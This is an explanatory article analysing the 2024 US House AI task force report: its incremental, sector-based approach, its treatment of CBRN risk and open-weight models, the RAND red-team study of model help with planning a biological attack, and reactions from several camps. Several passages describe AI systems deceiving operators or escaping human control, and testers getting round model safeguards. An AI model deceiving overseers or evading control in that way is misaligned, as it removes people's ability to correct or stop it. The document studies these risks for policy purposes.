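# The 2024 House AI task force report on frontier risk and incremental regulation

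## The task force and its case for incremental, sector-based rules

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, made up of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats from the US House, studied AI policy from February to December 2024. Its 273-page report, published on 17 December 2024, has chapters on fifteen subjects, including farming, copyright and national security. Its main advice to Congress is to regulate AI in small steps and to leave most of the work to the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and aviation. The report gives little space to the risk that the most capable models could cause a catastrophe, and readers have disagreed about whether that was a sensible judgement or a serious omission.

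A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse. Such harm could come from a person who uses a model to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Safety advocates want binding rules against these dangers. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and with few new rules, though many who favour that policy would not use the label.

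### Membership and mandate

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the task force on 20 February 2024 and each appointed twelve members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Both had some background in computing. Obernolte was working on a doctorate in AI when his sideline in video games took over, according to *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), a WTOP interview from the month before the launch. Lieu describes himself as "a recovering Computer Science major".

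The members sat on 20 different House committees, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). That mix is probably part of the reason the report divides AI up by subject, since House committees guard their authority over their own subjects.

The task force's mandate put American leadership in AI first. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) said the task force would explore how Congress could keep the country ahead "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate", and promised "bipartisan policy proposals". The report makes many recommendations but endorses no bill. Axios reported that members had disagreed over the wording of particular bills and that naming them proved counterproductive.

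More than 100 experts spoke to the task force. Industry figures including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic gave their views during the drafting, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024). The task force's report makes 66 findings. Its introduction gives the number of recommendations as 89, but its covering letter gives 85, and later accounts repeat one figure or the other.

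The members adopted all of the recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*. The recommendations are not binding, because a task force of this kind cannot pass laws or instruct agencies. This one finished its work when it delivered the report, and Obernolte said at the launch that the report would be effective only if future Congresses acted on it.

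### What else was on offer

The main competing proposal to the task force's approach was licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a similar framework under which an independent oversight body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

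Licensing is attractive because a licensing body can hold back a dangerous model before anyone uses it, while an agency that polices harmful outcomes usually acts after the first harm.

In January 2023 Lieu wrote in the *New York Times* that the country needed a dedicated agency for AI, and he proposed a commission to work out its design. A summary of his AI work that the Office of Ted Lieu (2024) issued in February 2024, the month the task force began, still linked to that article. Ten months later he signed a report that proposes no such agency. He may have changed his mind, or he may have settled for what twelve Republicans would also accept. His statement at the launch fits either explanation. In the release from the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), he said that finding consensus across party lines "is not easy"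 and called the report "only the first step".

A bipartisan Senate working group had already released a policy roadmap on 15 May 2024, but critics complained that it lacked specific calls to action and legislative proposals. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, judge that the House report goes further because the task force's members meant it as a starting point for policy in the next Congress, while the roadmap was more of a starting point for discussion. The House report is more detailed and ambitious, but it names no bills either.

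### The argument for small steps and existing regulators

Seven principles open the report. Policymakers should:

- identify whether an AI issue is new;
- promote innovation;
- protect against risks and harms;
- equip government to use AI;
- affirm the sector-specific structure of US regulation;
- take an incremental approach;
- keep humans at the centre of AI policy.

The first, the fifth and the sixth carry the case against a single large AI law.

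Under the novelty test, which comes first, Congress should ask before legislating whether AI has created a problem, significantly changed an old one, or left an old one as it was. The test is meant to avoid a second set of rules for conduct that the law already covers. At the launch, Obernolte gave cybertheft as an example of an old problem. Laws against it already exist, so he saw no need for new ones and wanted Congress to strengthen law enforcement instead. Sexual deepfakes are a fair example of a changed problem. Faked images are old, but AI lets almost anyone make a convincing one of a real person, and several task force members wanted quick action on sexual deepfakes.

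Most of the hard cases fall among the changed problems, where applying the test requires evidence. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so the policy question is whether a model makes it appreciably easier. That depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible. Loss of control is harder to fit in. It has no close predecessor in law, so the test would class it as new. That would mean old rules will not cover the problem, but Congress would still have to work out what the new ones should be.

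Under sectoral regulation, the agencies that already oversee each field also regulate the use of AI in it. This approach assumes that the danger of AI depends on how it is used. One office may use a language model to draft a birthday message, while another may use the same model to summarise a patient's history. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows what can go wrong in the second case and has legal power over medical devices. A new AI agency would have to acquire that knowledge for medicine, and do the same for aircraft and lending. Obernolte pointed out that the FDA had already issued nearly 1,000 permits for AI in medical devices, and that the regulators of road vehicles and aviation were working on AI in their own fields.

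"In America, we believe in regulating outcomes, not tools," Obernolte said at the launch. This approach also makes laws easier to draft, because lawmakers don't have to define AI. The report devotes an appendix to how hard that is.

Obernolte described the plan to WTOP as "hub and spoke". The agencies are the spokes, and the hub is presumably the shared federal support he listed at the launch: resources, technical talent, and standards for testing and evaluation. Nobody on the task force claimed that every regulator could manage alone. In *Rep. Sara Jacobs Secures Key Wins in Bipartisan AI Task Force Report* (2024), Jacobs, a California Democrat on the task force, counted stronger capacity in the sectoral agencies among her successes in the report.

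It was less clear how much money would follow. Obernolte also said that "many of these departments have the resources that they need already". Axios noted in the same story that Congress was then preparing a stopgap budget that would leave key technology agencies short of funds. Without the hub, each agency must find its own AI experts under the sectoral model.

The sector-based approach has a more basic limit for frontier models. A general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone puts it to use. The FDA can examine a diagnostic tool that a company builds on such a model, but in 2024 no sectoral regulator was responsible for judging the model itself before release. Obernolte told WTOP that no use of AI carries more consequential risk than a medical device that makes clinical decisions or sits inside a patient's body. His claim is reasonable about harm to one patient at a time, but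 it leaves out harm to very many people at once, which the licensing proposals were meant to address.

The third strand is an incremental approach, in which Congress legislates in limited steps. The report recommends that Congress act in a "targeted, achievable manner", check regularly whether its policies work, and update them as the technology and the evidence change. It justifies this by admitting that "we do not know what we do not know", which Lieu repeated almost word for word in his launch statement.

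The strongest argument for incremental rules is that AI is many technologies, and they change faster than Congress legislates. A comprehensive law written in 2024 would rest on guesses about what AI would be doing in 2027, and some of those guesses would be wrong. These mistakes would do more harm in a statute because statutes are hard to repeal and because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance better than small ones. Obernolte worried about "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage somewhere". Narrow laws limit the damage from any one mistake, and Congress can learn from each law before writing the next. Obernolte said at the launch that it would be "foolish to assume" Congress knew enough to pass "one big bill" and be done.

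This is a good argument about most of what the report covers. If a rule on AI in lending turns out to be too weak, some people lose money, evidence accumulates, and Congress can tighten the rule. But the argument holds only if early mistakes are survivable and Congress acts on the evidence.

Catastrophic risk puts the first condition in doubt, since a society may not get a second attempt after the first failure. A legislator who does not know what AI will do next also cannot be sure that it will stay harmless long enough to study. On timing, Obernolte said "we've got some runway". He was speaking about disagreements among members over AI in general, and his remark is a forecast; the report's principles include no argument for it.

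The second condition looked weak given that Congress's own record. Members had introduced more than 100 AI bills during the session, and most failed to advance, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. Obernolte seems to have seen the problem, since at the launch he suggested a special committee to steer AI bills through the House. According to a September 2026 item on Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence* page, Obernolte asked Republican leaders to set one up.

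### Did the task force reject a licence or an agency?

The task force report affirms the sectoral structure in its principles and recommends neither a licensing regime nor a new AI regulator. A reader can infer that the members did not want either, but the report makes its case by arguing in favor of existing regulators.

Obernolte made the rejection explicit at the press conference, where he told reporters that the United States should not follow other countries in setting up "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement" for AI. He named no countries that day, but a month earlier he and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, had both said they wanted to avoid the European Union's approach, which they considered onerous. Members of both parties at the launch also said they preferred sectoral regulators.

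Obernolte objected to a universal requirement, which would apply even to a start-up's scheduling tool. The proposals of 2023 were narrower, and a licence for a handful of frontier developers would not affect that start-up. His remarks don't address this narrower kind of licence. A later Congress could adopt it without contradicting any finding in the report, although it would go against the report's general direction.

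### The co-chairs on existing law and extreme risk

At the launch, Obernolte also argued that AI was "already largely regulated" in the United States and that the widespread fear that it was not was "absolutely not true", as Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) quotes him. This is a fair description of AI in medical devices or aviation, but it overstates how far the training and release of frontier models are regulated, for the reason already given.

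Reporters at the launch quoted neither co-chair on catastrophic risk, and when Obernolte talked about urgency that day, his example was intimate images made without consent. The report does recommend evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also finds too little evidence to restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and alter them.

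His November 2024 interview with WTOP is the closest thing to a statement of his view. He said the average American, asked about the chief dangers of AI, would describe an army of evil robots taking over the world, as in a *Terminator* film. He contrasted this with the serious issues the task force was studying: disinformation, national security, breaches of data privacy and cyber fraud. National security could include weapons of mass destruction, but he mentioned loss of control only as the plot of the film.

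### State law

The chapter on federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, shows the incremental approach at its most cautious. If Congress did nothing, states could write their own AI rules, and a company might face many different ones. The chapter says Congress could impose uniform national rules, forbid state action on AI for a fixed period, or set a federal minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or a maximum that they may not (a ceiling). It also gives the case for leaving states some room. As Kudrin and colleagues summarise it, state laws can fit local needs and allow experiments that a national law cannot.

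After laying out these options, the task force recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that apply to AI in each sector. That was easy for 24 members of two parties to agree on, but it left open whether Congress should set a federal floor or ban state action, which matters a good deal for frontier models. A state could still pass stricter rules against catastrophic risk under a federal floor, but not under a ban. If Congress passed a ban before writing its own rules, frontier developers would face no AI-specific law on catastrophic risk at either level.

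## What the report says about mass-casualty weapons, open models and loss of control

The task force discussed mass-casualty weapons mostly in seven pages on open and closed AI systems. This makes sense if the main worry is misuse, because a company that keeps its model's parameters private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and cut them off. The task force relied on NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. It explains that once a company publishes the parameters, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do. They can also pass on copies, which the developer cannot recall.

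The choice of chapter also narrowed the question, because a discussion of openness naturally focuses on whether open models need stricter rules than closed ones. The task force spent less time on whether frontier models of either kind could help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Materials, information and where to put the defences

The task force treats cyberattacks and CBRN weapons differently because an attacker needs different things for each. Breaking into a computer network takes a computer and skill but no special materials. The task force says these attacks "remain largely speculative", although a capable model might supply much of the skill, which could make cyberattacks a more urgent worry than CBRN weapons.

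A CBRN weapon requires physical materials, which a language model cannot provide. The task force therefore wants the government to strengthen its defences at the stage where an attacker has to obtain or make something physical. In biology, for instance, that could mean requiring companies that make custom DNA to check what their customers order. Such a check works equally well whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

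The chapter ends with four recommendations. Congress should encourage innovation and competition in AI models and keep monitoring the risks of open models. It should evaluate CBRN threats in light of AI's capabilities, which the task force assigns to six committees. Lawmakers should also focus on demonstrable harms and on the physical limits to making weapons, which means regulating physical tools rather than information that people can find without AI.

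This last piece of advice is sensible, though limited. Governments have long experience controlling dangerous materials but very little controlling the information in AI models. NTIA also thought that design information might not be the biggest obstacle to making a weapon, since someone still needs the right equipment and expertise to produce the agent.

But the advice covers only information that is available without AI, so it gives no guidance on new information that AI might create. NTIA distinguished language models, which mostly pass on what people already know, from biological design tools, which could create new information. The argument also separates information from physical work too neatly, because physical work takes expertise and a model might supply some of it. Some experts told NTIA that future models could become better laboratory assistants, and a person whose experiment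 keeps failing could then ask a model why.

Physical defences do nothing to stop cyberattacks, which according to the task force require no special materials. The case for not restricting models on cyberattack grounds therefore depends entirely on the attacks remaining speculative. NTIA's view in July 2024 was more mixed. It reported that Llama 2, one of Meta's open models, may already have helped attackers steal employees' login details, and it expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deception. It also noted that cheap hacking tools had been spreading for years without AI, and that defenders could use open models to find and fix the weaknesses attackers exploit.

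### Marginal risk and the missing evidence

The task force judged open models by their marginal risk, a test that it took from NTIA. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department to study models with published parameters, and NTIA drew on 332 public comments to do so. Under its definition, a risk from open models counts as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

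- The risk is greater when the parameters are public than when a developer keeps them private.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or too weak to fall under the executive order.
- The risk comes from future open models, over and above the open models that people can already download.

The last condition is there because nobody can withdraw a model's parameters once they are public, so a restriction works best before developers release the model.

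This is a good test for deciding whether to single out open models, because it stops Congress from banning one for giving answers that anyone can get from a search engine. But it is a poor test of whether frontier models are safe. If an open model and a closed one would give a weapon-maker the same large amount of help, the marginal risk of publishing the open one is zero under the first condition. NTIA saw this problem and warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

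The third condition has a subtler weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Ten models in a row could each add a little risk and pass, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A regulator who uses the test therefore has to track the total added risk as well as the risk each model adds.

NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It advised the government not to restrict the models "at this time". The task force concluded from the same evidence that there was "currently no reason" for restrictions.

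The two conclusions agree on what Congress should do next. The task force can also partly defend its wording by arguing that whoever proposes a restriction must justify it. Restrictions would have drawbacks, and NTIA listed several: less outside scrutiny of advanced models, less safety research by academics and non-profits, and pressure on developers to move to more permissive countries. Some commenters thought the First Amendment might protect the publication of parameters. An American restriction might also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing models.

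Even so, "no reason" is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. There may be reasons on both sides of a question that the evidence cannot settle, and the ease of removing a model's safeguards is at least some reason for caution. The task force moved from saying that nobody had shown enough danger to justify restrictions to something close to saying that there was nothing to restrict. The second claim leaves out how little anyone had measured.

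The change in wording matters more because of a timing problem that NTIA raised twice. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only once a dangerous model is out, which is too late for open models.

NTIA advised the government to prepare by collecting evidence, if necessary through compulsory audits and disclosures, and by setting thresholds for action in advance. It also wanted officials to measure how long open models take to catch up with the leading closed ones. Since NTIA expected this to take months or years, officials could test the best closed models to learn what risks open models might pose later. The task force also recommended monitoring, but none of its four recommendations sets a threshold for action.

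### Why a small added risk can matter

A marginal risk can have a low probability and still result in a large expected harm. The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that, without a certain open-weight model, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone carries out a biological attack that kills a million people. Suppose that publishing the model raises the chance to 1.2 in 1,000. The added probability is 0.2 in 1,000, or 1 in 5,000, and so:

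Expected additional deaths per year = 1/5,000 × 1,000,000 = 200

The figure of 200 is an average over many possible years. The model would cause no such deaths in nearly all of them, and far more than 200 in a very few.

Counting attacks would not reveal this added risk, because such an attack would happen about once in 1,000 years at the first probability and about once in 833 years at the second. A rule that Congress should act only on demonstrable harms would therefore not apply to this model until an attack had happened, and perhaps not even then, since investigators would have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model.

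The same arithmetic can favour publication. If the added probability were 1 in 5 million, the expected toll would fall to one death every five years, and few people would restrict a useful technology for that. Even at 200 expected deaths a year, a model that helped medical researchers save 300 lives a year would do more good than harm on average, though a legislator might still give extra weight to disasters a society could not recover from. If a ban removed only half the added risk because foreign models were still available, it would prevent 100 expected deaths a year instead of 200. The answer depends almost entirely on the added probability, which nobody in 2024 knew to within a factor of ten, or probably a hundred.

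### The RAND experiment

Some of the best evidence then available came from an experiment by RAND, an American policy research organisation, on whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. The task force cites RAND's first report on the project, from 2023, which gave preliminary findings that models could produce worrying text but left the practical effect to future research. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) presented the results in January 2024, eleven months before the task force published its report.

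The researchers wrote four scenarios and formed twelve three-person teams to play attackers. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others had the internet and one of two language models. The researchers assigned this access at random. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on a written plan. Most teams had some experience with biology and language models, but not all members were bioterrorism specialists.

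Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 (wholly unworkable) to 9 (without flaws), discussing their disagreements before giving final scores. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. An attack needs both parts to work, so this method penalises plans that are much weaker in one part than the other. One team scored 4.50 on operations but only 1.25 on biology, which gave it 2.37 overall, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

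Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The 0.22-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans reached the range that the researchers called satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan such an attack.

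With only twelve teams, the experiment could not rule out a modest effect. A standard calculation from the published scores gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The teams' scores varied far more than that. A separate team of people skilled at getting round models' safeguards got the highest score, 5.24, but the researchers credited its diligent reading of published science. Fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

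In interviews, teams using one of the two models said that it refused many detailed questions and that they went back to searching the internet. Refusals offer much less protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it to remove them, so this model's result may not apply to open models. The other model refused less often, and some users found its safeguards easy to get round. Its teams still scored lower on average than the teams with no model, perhaps partly because they had to check its answers. This suggests that the models of the time were limited by a lack of useful knowledge as well as by their safeguards.

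Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied planning but not laboratory work, which they expected to be harder. They also acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, so they could not say how long their result would hold. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that this experiment and another recent one were so limited that policymakers should use them to design better research rather than treat them as conclusive.

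The experiment supports the task force's view that biological attacks are hard for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Mouton and colleagues noted that a database of terrorism over the previous fifty years listed only 36 attacks with biological weapons out of 209,706 attacks, about 1 in 5,800, and that the median death toll of the 36 was zero. But this record is weak evidence about the risk from chatbots, because the danger, if there is one, is that they could remove the difficulty that kept such attacks rare.

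### Tests that the task force did not trust

In its chapter on research and standards, the task force describes current tests of AI models as unscientific and recommends research and standards to make them more rigorous. The criticism was fair in 2024, when developers mostly designed and ran their own tests and a model's score could change with the wording of the questions. The RAND experiment gives some idea of what a more scientific test involves. It had a comparison group, random assignment and outside judges, but was still too small to be decisive.

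If the tests are unscientific, however, they are as poor at showing that a model is safe as that it is dangerous. In its chapter on open models, the task force treats the lack of proof of danger as a reason to leave them alone. It could just as well have argued for requiring better tests before the most capable models are released, because their safety is unproven too. Such a requirement is much milder than a ban or a licence, and the members could have considered it without giving up their preference for small steps.

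According to Mouton and colleagues, Biden's executive order already required companies deploying the most advanced systems to test whether people could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government. The companies did not have to publish the findings. A later president could withdraw the order, so there was a case for Congress to decide whether to put the requirement into law.

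The same part of the report refers to "theoretical safety concerns". A concern may be theoretical because it is far-fetched, or because nobody has yet built a system capable enough to test it. Congress can reasonably ignore far-fetched concerns, but the second kind call for the research on testing that the task force recommends, and for some idea of what to do if the results are bad.

### The silence on loss of control

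The task force report does not discuss loss of control. The word "catastrophic" appears only once, in the title of a work cited in a footnote to the passage on evaluation. The members also listed 15 further topics for later study, and loss of control is not among them. The omission is therefore harder to explain by a shortage of time, since the list was for subjects the task force had not managed to cover.

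The passages closest to loss of control are in the national security chapter, which covers autonomous weapons and human control over nuclear launches. They mostly concern how much authority people choose to give a machine. A rule that a human must approve every nuclear launch settles that choice, but it does not provide a way to detect or stop a system that deceives its operators or gets around the limits they have set.

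The NTIA report from which the task force took its marginal-risk test reprints the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That definition gives three examples of the serious risks such a model might pose: helping non-experts with CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The task force's chapter on open models discusses the weapons and cyberattacks but not the evasion of control.

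NTIA's earlier analysis had also paid little attention to loss of control. Its section on public safety examines only CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, although its summary raises the question of whether open models help safety research more than they add to "new misuse or control risks". This may partly explain the task force's treatment of the subject, since it built on NTIA's analysis. Loss of control also fits awkwardly into a discussion of open models, because a system that deceives its operators could be dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone decides whether to publish its parameters.

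The members could have heard about the problem from the people they met. Their list of speakers includes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Altman, also on the list, had signed a statement that year ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list also includes Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was on OpenAI's board when it briefly dismissed Altman, and Clark, whose company's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Another speaker, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, held the opposite view, and had written in 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was a category error.

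A list of names does not show what each person told the members or how the members weighed it. The members may have found the worry unconvincing, as Obernolte's remarks about film robots suggest he did, or they may have disagreed and left out what they could not agree on.

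## How safety advocates and accelerationists read the report

Readers disagreed about this silence. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses in the three days after the report's publication. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the task force for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that campaigned for rules on frontier models, accused it of neglecting catastrophic risk. Both approved of much of the rest of the report, including its call for better tests of AI models.

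### What safety advocates objected to

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) responded the day the report came out. In *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe welcomed the report's support for AI standards, evaluations and research. CAIP also backed human control over nuclear weapons.

The task force accepted that some AI risks are new and that existing regulators might not cover them. The Center for AI Policy argued that the task force should therefore have explained how and when Congress would create new rules. It also criticized the task force for not discussing the risk that advanced AI agents could escape human control, which worried leading computer scientists and the heads of major AI companies.

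Green-Lowe made his case again in January 2025 in an article for The Hill, "How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety". According to the Center for AI Policy's summary, *Hill Op-Ed* (2025), part of his argument was that Congress had spent two years deliberating while companies released more powerful systems every few months. This directly challenges the incremental approach, which depends on timely revision.

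Nine days later the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) called the task force's conclusions "non-committal and high-level". In *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025), CAIP listed recommendations that Congress "monitor", "explore" or "consider" something. But it conceded that agreement on AI was hard to reach, and it asked Congress to make the task force permanent so that the members' expertise would not be wasted. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, had similarly said at the launch that he hoped the group would continue or become a select subcommittee, according to NOTUS.

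Some supporters of safeguards welcomed the report. MacKenzie's *House AI Task Force Releases Policy Plan* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the report a "full guidebook" for the next Congress. Carson expected "real legislative movement" in 2025, and his group's statement did not complain about the report's treatment of catastrophic risk.

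### Could AI coach an attacker?

CAIP's most specific charge was that the passage on CBRN weapons "implicitly assumes" AI will never be able to coach terrorists or rogue states effectively. This goes too far, because the task force asked six House committees to explore the threat and consider legislation, which suggests it had not ruled the threat out. CAIP quoted that recommendation in January, but as an example of putting off a decision.

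The task force's preference for physical defences does not depend on AI giving poor instructions either. A company that refuses to sell dangerous DNA stops a customer however good the AI's instructions are. Six months earlier, Lieu had also told Roll Call that AI instructions for chemical or biological weapons were "an issue we're looking at now" and that he and his colleagues were still gathering data (*Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024).

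CAIP still had a point that the task force relied heavily on those defences. Coaching may help an attacker get round the checks, so effective coaching would make the physical barriers weaker as well as more necessary. Checks on commercial suppliers also do less to stop a government, which can equip its own laboratories, but a government can hire scientists and has less need of a chatbot. Coaching is probably most worrying when it helps a small group with money and little expertise.

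A fairer criticism would be that the task force took the possibility seriously enough to ask for an investigation but set no deadline and, as with open models, no threshold for action.

### Rules before harm or after it

Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology, objected to the timing of the rules. Amina Fazlullah, its head of technology policy advocacy, told Iyer and Hendrix that an "ex-post" approach, which deals with harms after they happen, was insufficient. She wanted developers to build in safety from the start and disclose more about their systems, along with a national minimum standard that states could add to. She argued that Congress had waited to act on social media and that children and other users had been harmed as a result.

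Her main examples were existing harms, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, so she was not making CAIP's case about mass casualties. But her point about timing applies even more strongly to that case.

Carson drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same history. He said the difference between Congress's delayed response to social media and its approach to AI was "night and day". He counted research and bipartisan cooperation as progress, while Fazlullah looked at which protections were in force.

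Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest defence of waiting to regulate in the podcast interview *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI’s Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024). He thinks that rules imposed before any harm occurs treat developers as guilty until proven innocent, and that officials often cannot tell in advance where a complex system will do harm. He would therefore let companies release products and would rely on courts, existing laws and, where necessary, new rules to deal with problems afterwards.

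Thierer's main evidence is a comparison between the United States, which regulated the internet lightly from the 1990s, and the European Union, which regulated it more heavily. By his count, 19 of the 25 largest digital technology companies by market value are headquartered in the United States and only one in Europe. Regulation cannot explain all of this gap, because Europe also has many languages and less venture capital. The comparison is also about growth, and is little help in deciding how to prevent a rare disaster, because the early internet posed no comparable danger.

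Thierer's interviewer, Kevin Frazier, raised the safety advocates' reply that even a very unlikely outcome deserves attention if it could end humanity. Thierer dismissed such outcomes as "Chicken Little scenarios" with no basis in reality, and turned to the damage that regulation would do to smaller and open-source developers. That damage is serious and could outweigh a small enough risk, but he gave no reason to think the risk was that small.

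Thierer also separates regulating what goes on inside a model too sharply from regulating its results. Testers can ask a model for help with a weapon and judge its answers without understanding how it produced them. Such a pre-release test examines outputs, as Thierer and Obernolte both prefer, but it finds only the dangers testers think to look for.

### A regulator for frontier AI

CAIP's remedy was a new federal body, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Administration, with power to issue its own regulations. It could examine general-purpose models before release, which the sectoral agencies did not do. CAIP said little in its December statement about how the body would work. In April 2025 the group published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, with testing requirements for advanced systems, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Jason Green-Lowe* page. Green-Lowe had spent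 more than a decade as a product safety litigator and a compliance adviser to non-profits, which may help explain the emphasis on testing.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argued that a new AI agency could stifle innovation with bureaucracy, and repeated the task force's point that existing agencies know their fields. Their expertise is a good reason not to create one agency for all AI, but it is a much less persuasive argument against CAIP's proposal, because a frontier regulator would mainly need to understand a small number of very capable models.

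NetChoice's *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI* also states that the task force had "unequivocally rejected" a new agency. Obernolte had done so, but the task force's report had not. The wider campaign for federal oversight continued. In August 2026 a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, was following negotiations over two frontier AI bills, according to her Fortune article *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026).

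### Accelerationists and advocates of light regulation

Alliance for the Future, a group led by Brian Chau, came closest to an accelerationist reading. It focused on open-source AI and small companies, arguing that open models keep a few large firms from controlling the technology and that heavy rules favour those firms over small competitors. In the group's view, requiring a licence for frontier models would therefore hurt start-ups even if the rule didn't apply to them directly, because they build on models that larger companies publish.

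Alliance for the Future's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech* also credits the defeat of SB 1047 with turning Congress away from "speculative AI risks". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in September 2024. The link is plausible, since Democrats on the House science committee had opposed the bill, but the group offers no direct evidence that the defeat influenced the task force. Its claim that the bill would in effect have banned open-source AI is exaggerated, because the bill covered only models above a threshold of computing power and most open models were far below it.

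Chilson put more weight on the benefits of AI, pointing out that it could reduce harms people already suffer, such as fatal errors in medical diagnosis. If he is right, delay also leads to deaths, and a regulator who considers only the dangers of releasing a model will be too cautious. He agreed with the task force that current tests lack rigour, and wanted industry to lead the development of better ones.

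Thierer was more interested in the report's method, and he liked its flexible, step-by-step approach and its support for open models. He was also relieved by the change in tone since a Senate hearing in May 2023, where he recalled a senator suggesting that they start from the premise that AI wants to kill us. But he complained that the task force "completely punts" on state AI laws. He said he had urged the members to set a national ceiling on state rules and got "a very icy reception". In the podcast he called their recommendation of a study "chickening out".

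Thierer's complaint is in tension with his praise, because a broad ban on state rules would be a large step, taken before Congress knew what should replace them. He could reply that the ban would spare small companies hundreds of conflicting rules, and that Congress could add national rules later. Alliance for the Future also wanted Congress to override state laws in 2025, and Chilson complained of a "growing thicket" of them. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, was happier with the same chapter and thought it highlighted the benefits of a single national framework.

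Readers could support the task force's method without wanting faster AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, endorsed the report in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) because it matched the Chamber's own call for "sector-specific, risk-based" rules. A bank or hospital company can want predictable rules from a regulator it already knows and have no view on how quickly frontier models should improve.

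### Critics who fit neither camp

Kate Brennan, associate director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the task force was "heavily tipped in favor of AI adoption". She said its report described bias, discrimination and worker displacement but offered few meaningful remedies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024) was more welcoming, but it also stressed that faulty systems had already denied people medical care or mortgages. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, drew attention to the report's call for narrow laws against concrete harms. Chilson also liked the focus on demonstrable harms, partly as a defence against broader regulation.

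### Did the task force reject the risk?

Obernolte's remarks about film robots give Chilson's reading some support. The report also doesn't mention loss of control, even in its list of topics for later study. Someone who thought the danger was serious would probably have mentioned it somewhere in 273 pages.

But the members could have rejected a risk only by considering it and concluding that it was unreal or too small to matter. They published no such conclusion, and their silence could just as well reflect disagreement among them. Thierer also praised their humility about how much they knew, which is hard to reconcile with a confident dismissal of the worst outcomes.

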